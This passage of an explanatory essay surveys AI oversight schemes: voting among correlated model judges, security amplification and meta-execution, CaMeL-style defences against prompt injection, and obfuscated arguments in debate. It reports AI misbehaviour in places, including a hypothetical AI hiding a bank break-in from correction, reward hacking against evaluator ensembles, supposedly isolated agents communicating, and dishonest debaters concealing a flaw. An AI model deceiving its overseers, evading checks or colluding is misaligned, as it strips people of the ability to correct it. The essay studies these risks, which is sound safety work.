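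Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as cost rises, provided that the answer that checkers are most likely to approve is safe. They extrapolate that reaching one failure in a trillion would take about 109 times the original cost in their first test and 160 times in their second. Those figures rest on samples of 100 and 50 answers, which provide almost no evidence about rare bad answers that checkers would find especially convincing. If checkers are more likely to approve one bad answer than any good one, adding checkers and raising the threshold will eventually select that bad answer nearly every time. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can completely rule this out when the number of possible answers is enormous.

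A stricter threshold also leaves more questions undecided. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) measures this with "trust", the probability that a consensus answer is right, and "yield", the probability that the voters reach a consensus. If the drug review required three independent workers to give the same answer, about 3 of its 1,111 questions would be left undecided. A person could easily check those three, but she would never see the errors that all the workers shared, because the workers would agree on those questions.

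### How often models make the same mistake

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and the system takes a vote among their outputs. According to the history in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), failures of separately written programs were strongly correlated. Most of the coincident failures came from a few kinds of mistake, often in the same difficult geometric calculations. Voting could still improve reliability, but by less than if the failures had been independent.

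Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, show a similar pattern. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that averaging several reward models made it harder for a language model to earn high scores for bad answers, especially when the reward models came from separate initial training runs. This didn't solve the problem, because the reward models all shared some error patterns. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against a group of evaluators first improved at school mathematics, then got worse while its scores kept rising. Checking for disagreement among the evaluators wouldn't necessarily have revealed the decline, because it can't detect an error they all share, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows.

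Models from different companies also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure.

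A convenient way to express the loss is the number of independent voters that a group is worth. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, that number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent voters, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for independent voters of the same accuracy. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. (The right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.)

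Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models. Their judges chose the better of two answers on 400 pairs:

| Judges | Worth in independent judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small open models | 3.75 | 63% | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 1.64 | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
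| Six leading and five small models | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

(Ties counted as wrong, which lowered the first group's majority in particular.)

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Adding weaker models made the group more independent, but its majority vote was no more accurate than that of the best three. Builders should therefore consider accuracy as well as independence when choosing models for a vote.

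When errors are rare, a correlation of ρ between two voters means that if one errs, the other has roughly a ρ chance of erring on the same question. The assumption that workers share a tenth of their errors corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, well below most of these measurements. If three workers who each erred 0.1% of the time shared 56% of their errors, the drug review would fail about 46% of the time. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether correlations from hard judgements carry over to very easy questions. A correlation between pairs also doesn't determine how often a whole group fails together.

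The Towers of Hanoi results suggest that voting may work better on easy questions. In two runs of the same model on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. The model could do the task and made only occasional slips, so asking again usually gave the right answer. The judges' errors more often came from misunderstandings or wrong preferences, which other models trained on similar text shared. Voting corrects random slips much better than it corrects shared misunderstandings. It will therefore help factored cognition if splitting really does reduce hard judgements to easy steps, but will help little if some step in the tree still requires the hard judgement.

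Some of the measured agreement between models comes from errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models had answered incorrectly, and found some where the models agreed because the official answer was wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that votes across models can outperform models specially trained to score reasoning steps, if the voters' errors are different enough. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

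Superficial variety may not be enough to make the voters' errors less correlated. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each voter, which could help when a particular phrasing confuses the model. But when Hossain and colleagues gave judges two quite different styles of prompt, errors on their main test were as strongly correlated across styles as within them. A builder can instead have workers reach the answer from different evidence. In the drug review, the misleading "own decision" entries would fool every worker who recounted the withdrawal forms. A worker who compared the last blood tests of the patients who left with those of the patients who stayed wouldn't depend on what the clinic staff wrote, and might find that many more of those who left had been ill than the forms suggest.

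## Limiting what each worker sees to guard against misleading inputs

Having workers use different evidence protects a review against mistakes by careless clinic staff. It helps much less if somebody writes the report to deceive its reviewers, because that person can shape all the evidence. Voting among copies of the same worker can't help, since a passage that misleads one copy will mislead them all.

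Christiano illustrated the difference with a person who, on one day in a million, feels an irresistible urge to do damage. Two out of ten copies of that person will almost never feel it on the same day, so a vote among them prevents the damage. But if a clever argument would persuade the person to sabotage the group, it would persuade every copy that sees it. Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for combining workers into a group that is harder to mislead than any of its members.

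### Making bad inputs harder to find

Christiano measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly, meaning that it fails to do even roughly what people want. He prefers this to measuring the share of inputs that are bad, because an attacker who knows where to look may find a bad input quickly even if only one in a trillion is bad. Bad inputs can exist without causing trouble in practice if finding one would take longer than anyone could keep searching.

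He wants each round of amplification to multiply an attacker's search effort. Suppose an attacker needs one day to defeat the original system. If each round adds a day, 20 rounds raise the time to three weeks. If each round doubles the time, they raise it to about a million days, or nearly 2,900 years.

The starting worker must already be fairly secure, since nothing will help one who fails on ordinary inputs. The method also has to work against flaws that nobody has identified, because the attacker may be cleverer than the defenders. It removes only weaknesses that came from the human, and training can add new ones that need a separate remedy.

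Inputs can be misleading even when no one intends them to be. When developers train a model hard to win people's approval, the training selects for outputs that people rate highly, which may include some they rate highly only because they misjudge them.

### Reading a sentence that nobody sees

Christiano proposes meta-execution, in which no worker sees the whole input or the whole line of reasoning. Workers exchange messages made of text and pointers. A worker starts with one message and can open a pointer, create a new worker, send a worker a question and read the reply, or finish by answering whoever asked.

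Suppose the drug report contains the sentence "Eleven patients in the drug group stopped treatment after their liver enzymes rose." The workers might handle it like this:

1. A worker receives the question "Is the sentence with the list of words [A] evidence that the drug did harm?" She leaves [A] closed and asks another worker what the sentence means.
2. That worker considers the 12 places where a list of 13 words can be cut in two. For one of these cuts, she asks for the likely meanings of [B], which stands for "Eleven patients in the drug group", and of [C], which stands for the rest.
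3. Other workers cut [B] and [C] again, until somebody opens a pointer and reads a single word, such as "enzymes".
4. The meanings come back as messages with pointers. [B] is "a phrase that refers to [D]", and [C] is "the claim that somebody did [E] after [F]".
5. "After" can mean "later than" or "because of". A worker asks how plausible each reading is in a report on a drug trial, and passes both up with her estimates.
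6. The first worker learns that the sentence probably means "[D] did [E] because of [F]". She asks whether [F] is a sign of harm. A worker who knows that [F] is a rise in liver enzymes replies that it is.

Splitting sentences into words is very slow. There are more than 200,000 ways to group 13 words into nested pairs, although workers who save and reuse their results need to interpret only 91 different stretches of text. Christiano proposes spreading the work over several rounds. In one round, workers split a document into sentences and read each sentence whole. After distillation, the next round can split sentences into words.

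A worker now reads a version of the input that her colleagues have rephrased, and they try not to show her anything she would handle badly. An attacker who controls the original input has to get past those colleagues as well as the worker.

### A magic phrase, a compelling argument and a broken intuition

Christiano tried the method on three imaginary weaknesses. In the simplest, a worker fails completely whenever she sees, or even thinks of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, a worker might handle "the claim that [A] doesn't have the property [B]" without seeing the full phrase. Workers can also vary their own wording at random, so that an outside attacker can't predict exactly what they will write. The attacker then has to get the workers to produce the phrase themselves, which is probably much harder than writing it into a report.

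The phrase could still appear by chance in a long computation. If each of a million messages had a one-in-a-billion chance of containing it, the chance that it appeared somewhere would be 0.1%. Since such accidents are random, voting can deal with them. Christiano conceded that nothing would protect a worker who fails on a common phrase such as "one more".

A harder case is an argument that convinces people although it shouldn't. Rewording the argument doesn't solve this, because someone still has to judge whether it is good. Workers can at least judge it in pieces, by asking "Does [X] follow from [Y] and [Z]?" instead of reading it all and noticing whether they feel convinced. In Christiano's view, a person has misjudged an argument if, after fully understanding how it persuaded them, they would think it shouldn't have. Workers can therefore record the steps that led them to agree and ask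 whether those steps should have convinced anyone. If a single step is at fault, splitting it further may expose the mistake.

But an argument might pass every level of checking. The workers would find it convincing, the record of how it convinced them would look sound, and so would the record of how they checked that record. If such an argument exists, no number of rounds can make defeating the system harder than finding that argument. Christiano recognised this limit but struggled to construct a plausible example, and he suggested that such an argument may be convincing for reasons people endorse.

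This is the weakest part of Christiano's reasoning. His definition requires a full understanding of how the argument persuaded people, but the workers have only a record of their own steps. The regulator approved of counting withdrawals from the forms until she learned how clinic staff filled them in. A dishonest author could include a rule for counting withdrawals, a section that defends the rule, and an appendix that defends the section. Workers who checked each against the next would find that they agreed, and would never learn how staff filled in the forms. Extra levels of checking help only if one of them brings in evidence that the author doesn't control, or catches a kind of mistake that the other workers share. The lack of an example is also weak evidence, because Christiano designed the method to withstand attackers cleverer than the people trying to think of one.

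His last case is a broken intuition. People make some judgements in a few seconds and can't explain them any further. In the drug review, one such judgement might be whether a certain amount of liver damage is acceptable when the disease is otherwise fatal. An attacker could make the whole review depend on a judgement of this kind that people reliably get wrong.

Christiano suggests asking about many random variants of the case, looking for reasons why intuition might be unreliable there, and treating the response as one piece of evidence among several. These are good precautions, and comparing variants will reveal inconsistencies such as accepting a treatment that 90% of patients survive but rejecting one that kills 10%. But it won't reveal a bias that affects every variant equally, such as giving too little weight to slow, chronic harm. Christiano questions whether a response that passes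 all these tests should still count as a weakness, but passing shows only that the response is consistent, and a consistent bias could still get a dangerous drug approved.

### How simple a question must be

Christiano later tried to state more exactly why splitting should help. Imagine that a thoughtful person produces questions at random, using any harmless method she likes, and let µ(Q) be the probability that she produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is

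k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Using base-2 logarithms, a question that a worker would produce once in 1,024 attempts has a complexity of 10 bits. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack, a question that makes a worker stop cooperating with the people she serves. Let k⁰ be the complexity at which workers stop splitting questions. If k⁰ is below kᴬ, and every question above k⁰ splits into simpler ones, workers can break up a dangerous question until every piece is too simple to be dangerous. The group can then withstand questions that would defeat one worker, and a group made of such groups can withstand still more complex ones.

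The pieces have to be simpler in this particular sense, which depends on how much they reveal about the original question. Christiano assumes that half the time the person picks a random question, splits it into N subquestions, and produces one of those at random. Let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the questions that could lead to a subquestion Q′. Each Qᵢ then contributes µ(Qᵢ) × 1/2 × 1/N to the probability of Q′. The person can also reach Q′ in other ways, so

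µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

This guarantees that Q′ is simpler than the question it came from as long as that question makes up at most 1/(2N) of the sum Σµ(Qᵢ). With 16 subquestions the limit is 1/32, and since 32 = 2⁵, each subquestion must drop about 5 bits of information about the original. "When did [A] happen?" reveals little about the original, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu. A worker who sees "Did the patient on page 212 leave because of liver pain?" can infer much more, because hardly anything except a review of this drug would lead to that question.

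Christiano suggested testing directly whether such simple questions would be safe. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce about two million. They could generate many questions at each attempt and test only the suspicious ones. By looking in likely places, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling. He therefore thought a team could find out whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contained an attack. He would feel fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and quite unsafe with 10³⁰, but he didn't know where in between the danger would begin.

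Dropping 5 bits per subquestion only guarantees that questions don't become more complex. If each subquestion dropped 8 bits, complexity would fall by at least 3 bits per level, so it could take 25 levels to get from questions that come up once in 10³⁰ attempts to questions that come up once in 10⁸. If each question had 16 subquestions, the bottom level of that tree would have about 10³⁰ workers. Nobody could run a tree that large, so the scheme depends on distillation after every few levels.

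Christiano said this could not possibly be the right definition of complexity. He expected a better one to need a method of splitting questions in which any small set of subquestions leads back to a much larger set of possible questions. Another problem is that µ describes what a well-meaning person would think of asking, and an attacker might start with a question she would almost never produce.

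Even with a better definition, the argument would cover only inputs that make a worker stop cooperating. If the report lists 4 patients as having left when 40 did, the false figure is about as simple as an input can be, and a perfectly loyal worker will pass it on. Workers who are each loyal can also do harm as a group.

### What workers lose by seeing less

Wei Dai objected to meta-execution using the example of translating French, a skill that people often can't explain. A translator who never sees a whole sentence can't apply what she knows. Christiano proposed to keep splitting the inputs anyway. Translations would get worse with each round, until the system might be unable to translate French and could only recommend a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion or so most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of this overseer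 could still reach any answer that matters by learning from dictionaries, databases and human experts, and by working out when to trust them.

Dai asked Christiano to try the method on a subtly ambiguous sentence, which said that "some of the undisciplined children in his class" could sit still only very briefly. Christiano's sketch split the sentence in two, listed meanings for each half, and combined them into the ordinary reading. On another reading, undisciplined children in the class tended to be unable to sit still. Christiano wasn't sure that workers could find this second reading without searching a very large collection of examples.

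Such a system also has trouble learning from its mistakes. If a customer reports a bad translation, somebody has to find the faulty step in an enormous tree. A programmer would look for intermediate results that sounded wrong, but workers who see only a small part of the task have given up the intuition this requires. William Saunders, a researcher who took part in the discussion, suggested working backward from the corrected answer and asking at each point which reply would have to change to produce it. Dai doubted that this would work when several replies could have contributed to the error.

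His more serious objection was that being helpful, like translating, may depend on knowledge people can't put into words. To help someone, a person has to work out what a request means, guess what the other would object to, and judge when to check with them. Workers who see only fragments could therefore lose some of the good conduct that was the reason for starting with people, and take requests literally without noticing that they are ambiguous. The system could try to relearn this conduct from people outside it, but if it showed them whole situations it might mislead them, and if it showed them fragments they couldn't pass on what they knew.

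Christiano's defence relied on distinguishing honest mistakes from intentional harm. If an AI asked to make money breaks into a bank because it doesn't realise the user would object, he counts this as a lack of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it also hid the break-in so that nobody could correct it. He thinks an AI can more plausibly avoid that kind of active deception than every misunderstanding. This makes the impoverished overseer's task easier, but the overseer still has to recognise when an action would deceive people or take control away from them, and Dai argued that people's sense of this may not break down into small tasks either.

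### Narrow and wide views

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) pointed out that people discussing Christiano's programme often had two different workers in mind. A worker with a wide view spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task and reads as much of the material as she can. A worker with a narrow view can receive only messages from a limited set, and passes everything else on through pointers. Saunders calculated that a set of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ messages corresponds to about 10 to 38 words of typical English, or two to seven words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000.

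Christiano's figure for typical English is probably generous. At the common estimate of about one bit per letter, the range would be closer to 5 to 18 words. Ought's judges of music reviews could read 650 characters, or roughly 110 words, far more than he considered safe. Even so, the film-review judges missed scattered evidence, and they would presumably miss more with narrower views.

Christiano thought very narrow views could still be enough for some tasks that seem to require seeing everything. He had played three rounds of a game in which two people argue about what a picture shows. One player might say it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this with simpler claims about lines and angles, until the judge can settle the dispute by looking at a single pixel. He believed the honest player could win quite easily. This suggests that good explanations exist for pictures.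 But the players could see the whole picture when they chose their claims, whereas workers in a tree would have to find the explanation from fragments.

Narrow views also change where the reasoning comes from. A worker with a narrow view can receive only a finite set of messages, so a builder could record a person's response to each one and replace her with a table, much like the explicit core of reasoning that Christiano hoped to find. If a table couldn't do the task, workers with narrow views couldn't either. As Saunders observed, such a system doesn't really learn to reason from people, because they have to work out explicitly how to reason, including how to split tasks without losing control of the system, before it can learn from them.

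The main arguments for trusting factored cognition therefore apply to different versions of it. Workers with wide views bring common sense and can notice when something is odd, but a misleading passage may persuade one of them, who can then pass it on to the others. Workers with narrow views are harder to corrupt, but they bring less of the human judgement that people endorsed in the first place. Saunders warned against finding the wide version plausible and then applying Christiano's confidence to it, since that confidence was mostly in the narrow version. Christiano also left open the possibility of letting overseers keep wide views and relying on special training to make the final model behave well even in the worst case.

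Moderate limits on what each worker sees may be worthwhile. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested separate contexts that each held a complete subquestion in ordinary language, and these still protected considerably against biased prompts, with a small loss of accuracy. But those biases were crude, so the result doesn't show how much protection to expect against someone who designs an input to defeat the system.

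### Why researchers stopped discussing it

Christiano wrote in a note he later added to his proposal that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it had become clear to him that meta-execution can't work on its own. He didn't explain why in the note.

*Prize for probable problems* (2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that Christiano's whole approach was doomed. Eric Langlois won $3,000 of it for a strong objection about meta-execution. He argued that workers who pass pointers and follow general instructions can together carry out any computation, so an input might lead the group to run a harmful procedure even though each worker saw only a harmless piece of it. He thought any group flexible enough to answer general questions would probably have this weakness, because computer systems often turn out to be able to run arbitrary programs when nobody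 designed them to.

Langlois credited Saunders with the further point that narrow views could make such an input harder to notice. In the drug review, a person who read the whole appendix might see that it was meant to manipulate her, while workers who each read one word never could. In the discussion after the prize announcement, Christiano wrote that an earlier comment from another critic had forced him to lower his overall goals for security amplification, but he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

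Years later, Dai asked why hardly anyone discussed security amplification or meta-execution any more. He had searched LessWrong and found one passing reference in three years. He wondered whether people no longer considered the problem important, had run out of ideas, or were too few to work on all the problems in the field. Someone replied that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents, and that it wouldn't necessarily behave well as a whole. The reply gives a reason to doubt the approach but doesn't explain why people stopped working on it.

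No single explanation seems to be established, though the note, Langlois's objection and the loss of ability would each have discouraged researchers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, still pursues a related idea. One of its researchers describes the aim of breaking a large, frightening system into pieces that "can't conspire against you". The same researcher says it is an extremely bad approach to rely on the fact that a single neuron can't deceive anyone and study a neural network one neuron at a time. ARC applies the idea to analysing trained models, so its work doesn't show whether workers with narrow views can do useful reasoning.

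### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A simpler form of the problem has become urgent now that language models read email and web pages. Text from a stranger can contain instructions, and a model may follow them as though its user had written them. Engineers call this prompt injection. Training can make a model less likely to follow such instructions but doesn't guarantee that it won't, so some designers keep untrusted text away from the component that chooses the system's actions.

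*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents a design of this kind, called CaMeL. One model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The program refers to outside text through variables, much as workers in meta-execution use pointers. When the program needs a detail from the text, such as the date of a meeting, it calls a separate model that can read the text but can't use any tools. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before the program uses a tool. The software can therefore block the program from sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

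Outside text can't add steps to the program, even if it fools the model that reads it. This is a firmer guarantee than Christiano's because it doesn't depend on how hard it is to find a bad input. The protection makes the system somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a test of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Some tasks don't fit the design at all. If a user writes "Do what Anna's email asks", the planning model can't list the steps because they depend on what Anna wrote.

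CaMeL protects a system's actions better than its conclusions, and a drug regulator mainly needs a correct conclusion. A misleading appendix couldn't make the system send patient records to a stranger or cancel a planned check for liver damage. But it could still lead the model that reads it to report "no harm", and the program would pass that answer to the regulator. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL doesn't prevent such false summaries. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, also from 2025, describes a way to contain the damage, in which a separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. If the regulator's system treated each of the report's 600 pages as a document, a misleading page could corrupt the answer for that page but not for the other 599.

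Isolation works less well when the plan has to change in response to what the system reads. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, from 2026, applies the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model has to write out all possible branches before it sees anything, and the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. What appears on the screen can still influence which planned branch the agent follows.

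A drug review has the same difficulty, because a strange blood value on page 90 should lead to new questions about a death on page 400. A builder could let readers alert the planner by choosing from a list of 32 findings. Each alert would carry at most 5 bits, so a misleading page could at worst suppress an alert or trigger the wrong one of 32 follow-ups that people had already approved. But readers could not alert the planner to a kind of harm that nobody had put on the list.

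## When every step looks sound and the whole goes wrong

Suppose voting has removed every random error from the drug review, and no passage in the report can mislead a worker. The review could still fail, because each of the 1,111 workers is responsible for one small question and nobody is responsible for the combined effect of their answers. Premise 2 of the induction, that amplification turns a trustworthy reasoner into a trustworthy group, therefore needs a separate argument.

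### A bureaucracy in which nobody sees the whole

Yudkowsky made this objection in his 2018 critique. He had asked Christiano what a large group would look like before training compressed it into a faster model. Christiano described people who each work for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky argued that a person's good intentions affect only what that person understands. If thousands of kind, honest people were trained to operate a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time, their kindness would have no effect on whether it designed a vaccine or a weapon. Letting them refuse to write a symbol wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell from a single symbol when to refuse.

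His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, an example that Wentworth later used too. Training repeatedly adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. Ordinary methods use only the slope, which shows what small change would reduce the errors fastest. It also helps to know the curvature, or how the slope itself changes, because a long step is safer where the slope changes slowly. A complete description of the curvature is a table called the Hessian, H, with an entry for every pair of parameters. For a network with a million parameters, that is a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation never writes the table out. If g(θ) is the slope at parameters θ, v is a direction and ε is a small number, then

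Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε.

Two measurements of the slope therefore show how it changes in the direction v, and repeating this for well-chosen directions gives a good step.

Yudkowsky asked how a series of workers could invent this method if each starts the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and then stops. Acceleration gives people a rough idea of a second derivative, but he knew of no everyday comparison that would let someone without calculus design anything with it. As far as he could see, the group could succeed only by carrying out the steps of some larger reasoning process that none of its members understood. They then couldn't tell whether the method served a good or bad purpose. In a worse case he described, the group improves its ideas by trial and error, keeps whatever its members approve of most, and so tends to produce ideas that are good at winning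 approval from people who don't understand them.

Christiano replied that he had never relied on the claim that good parts make a good whole. He thought systems go wrong because of specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that select whatever does best by a standard that differs from what people want. His plan was to start with weak reasoners that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such a process, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could together carry out a harmful search, and that this would put the programme "back to square one". He suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results and running the experiment. He thought groups could do things that seemed to him harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation.

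This reply shows that the programme doesn't rest on a simple fallacy, but two questions remain in dispute. The first is how to tell a harmful search from a harmless one. A worker who considers ten explanations for a death and keeps the most likely is also searching, and the review would be useless without her. The second is whether a group can become much more capable without searching in ways its members don't understand. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about whether thinking can be split, which Wentworth also doubted. Showing that a group had found the right answer wouldn't settle it, because the group might have found the answer through a search its members didn't understand. Experimenters would also have to test whether the workers could explain between them how the method worked and what it was for.

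### Ideas that spread and questions that add up

Christiano himself described two ways a group of corrigible workers could become incorrigible. In one, ideas spread through the group because they are good at spreading. Wentworth gave an example in the discussion of his critique. A worker deep in the tree ignores her question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If her argument is gripping, the worker above her may pass it on whether or not it is true.

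A small calculation shows how quickly this could matter. Suppose that one in a thousand workers at the bottom sends such a message, that every other worker receives ten replies, and that she passes on each alarming message with probability f. If q is the share of workers at one level who send such a message, the share at the next level up is

1 − (1 − fq)¹⁰,

which is about 10fq while q is small. If f is below 10%, the messages die out on the way up. If f is 30%, their share roughly triples at each level at first. It reaches 2.7% after three levels, the height of the drug review's tree, and about 97% after ten. No worker in this calculation means any harm, and each ignores most of the alarms she receives.

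Real messages would also change as workers rephrased them, and the most gripping versions would spread furthest. Christiano feared that some of these patterns would come to act like agents, producing whatever behaviour best served their own ends. A message might come to include advice on whom to tell and which objections to ignore. Wentworth added that people reflexively tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, which helps those answers spread. Another participant suggested that a group of scientists who could test many of the tree's answers in a laboratory would be less vulnerable, because a gripping claim could fail an experiment.

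Christiano thought this problem could probably be solved by applying reliability and security amplification to groups as well as to individuals, though he said that researchers lacked the tools to analyse it. Voting would help little, because the messages that reach the top are the ones that most workers find convincing. The remedy therefore depends mainly on security amplification, so the doubts about meta-execution apply to it too. The tree structure gives some protection, because workers exchange only questions and answers, but builders have to enforce that separation. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

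In the other kind of failure, harmless subquestions add up to a search that nobody checks. Christiano's example is a group that first asks "What does the user want?" and then asks which behaviour is best according to the answer. In the drug review, the first answer might be that the regulator wants a clear decision soon, with few complaints afterwards. Other workers then compare possible reports and choose the one that best fits this answer. That report might leave out the patients who withdrew early, because mentioning them would delay the decision. The answer was only a rough sketch of what she wanted, but the workers treated it as complete. Nobody in the tree has a reason to check with her, and a report that discourages her from asking questions may even fit the answer better.

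Christiano conceded that sensible workers aren't enough to prevent this. They would also have to understand which kinds of optimisation make a system incorrigible, and avoid them. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person could conceivably do so already, but he expected success mainly because he expected the theory to improve. This seriously limits what endorsed reasoning can guarantee, because a careful person would approve of both questions on reading them and object only after seeing how they work together.

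A team could put a rule in its workers' manual, such as "Use a guess about someone's wishes to decide what to ask them, never as a score to maximise." A worker with a wide view might manage to follow it, but one with a narrow view who receives "Which of [A] and [B] does better on [C]?" can't tell that [C] is a guess about the regulator's wishes.

Christiano more broadly hopes that the group will know about any such process inside it. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he writes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is "ascription universal", which roughly means that the whole system is better informed than any particular simpler computation. This requirement is more specific than being able to reach any answer that matters. If some process in the tree has in effect worked out that leaving out the withdrawals will win approval, the group as a whole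 should also know this and be able to tell the regulator when she asks. That would help with both kinds of failure, but someone would have to establish that HCH has this property, and a group can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, described this last difficulty after testing debate with people. Two debaters argued about a physics problem in front of a judge who knew less physics. The researchers changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of their words, but they found no rule that stopped what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate, although both knew the conclusion was false.

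Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. Quick tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but they don't reveal which. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because it has none below some number X and none above X. She chooses X so that a factor seems equally likely on either side. Her opponent knows that at least one of these two claims is false. If he could reliably say which, at this step and each later one, he could find the factors, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

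A similar trick works for almost any claim. Let F be the false claim that the drug harmed nobody, and suppose that both experts know it is false because too many patients in the drug group died. The dishonest expert splits F into two claims:

- A: The drug did not harm the liver.
- A ⇒ F: If the drug did not harm the liver, it harmed nobody.

If the drug harmed the liver, A is false. The second claim then counts as true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If the drug harmed only some other organ, A is true and the second claim is false. Exactly one of the two claims is false in either case, so an opponent who has no idea which organ was affected can only give each a 50% chance of being false.

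The expert now defends each claim in the same way. For A, she picks a new statement B that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both

B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.

Together these two claims imply A. If A is true, both are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, the left one if B is true and the right one if B is false. After n rounds of such splitting, an argument for a false A has 2ⁿ claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

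Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, each about 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has a 50/1,024 ≈ 4.9% chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, all 50 claims she checks are sound. She would have to check 922 for a 90% chance of finding the flaw. After 20 rounds there are more than a million claims, and 50 checks would find the flaw about once in 21,000 attempts.

A judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same. Even when every step of a 1,024-step argument is true, a dishonest opponent can claim that each step has a 0.1% chance of being false and that one of them surely is. Barnes and Christiano sketched honest arguments for their physics problems, which had around 30 steps when less than half of the argument was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest debater.

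Obfuscated arguments undercut Harth's case that splitting exposes errors, because the explanation still contains a false item but the critic can't find it. Earlier theoretical results had avoided the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have realistic limits, a judge can trust essentially only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify in full. They also thought that many important decisions have no argument short or robust enough for full verification.

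A tree of cooperative workers faces the same problem, even without a dishonest debater. The discussion under *Debate update* explains that the equivalent for amplification is a split that contains questions the model can't answer. Someone looking at part of the tree can't always tell a bad split that led to a wrong answer from a good split that led to a right one. A worker who sincerely believes the drug is harmless might choose the claims about the liver herself, and the workers below her might each reasonably report finding nothing wrong.

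One reader proposed that each debater write out the full argument in advance, so that the other could search it for unsupported statements. This works only when the argument is short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that it often won't be, because the version a human can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning is short. Another reader suggested that the honest debater argue that the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may know this only from having solved enough problems to feel that one approach is messy and another clean, and that this feeling is hard to justify to a layperson step by step.

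It isn't clear how often a tree of well-meaning workers would produce such arguments by accident. Barnes and Christiano's work shows that skilled people can do it on purpose in at least one subject. They believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they had studied, but they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

### Putting probabilities on the pieces

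Judges could still rely on arguments that remain correct unless many of their steps are wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, build a new form of debate on this idea. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and defends it. The other, the estimator, never has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each part is to be true. In outline:

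1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
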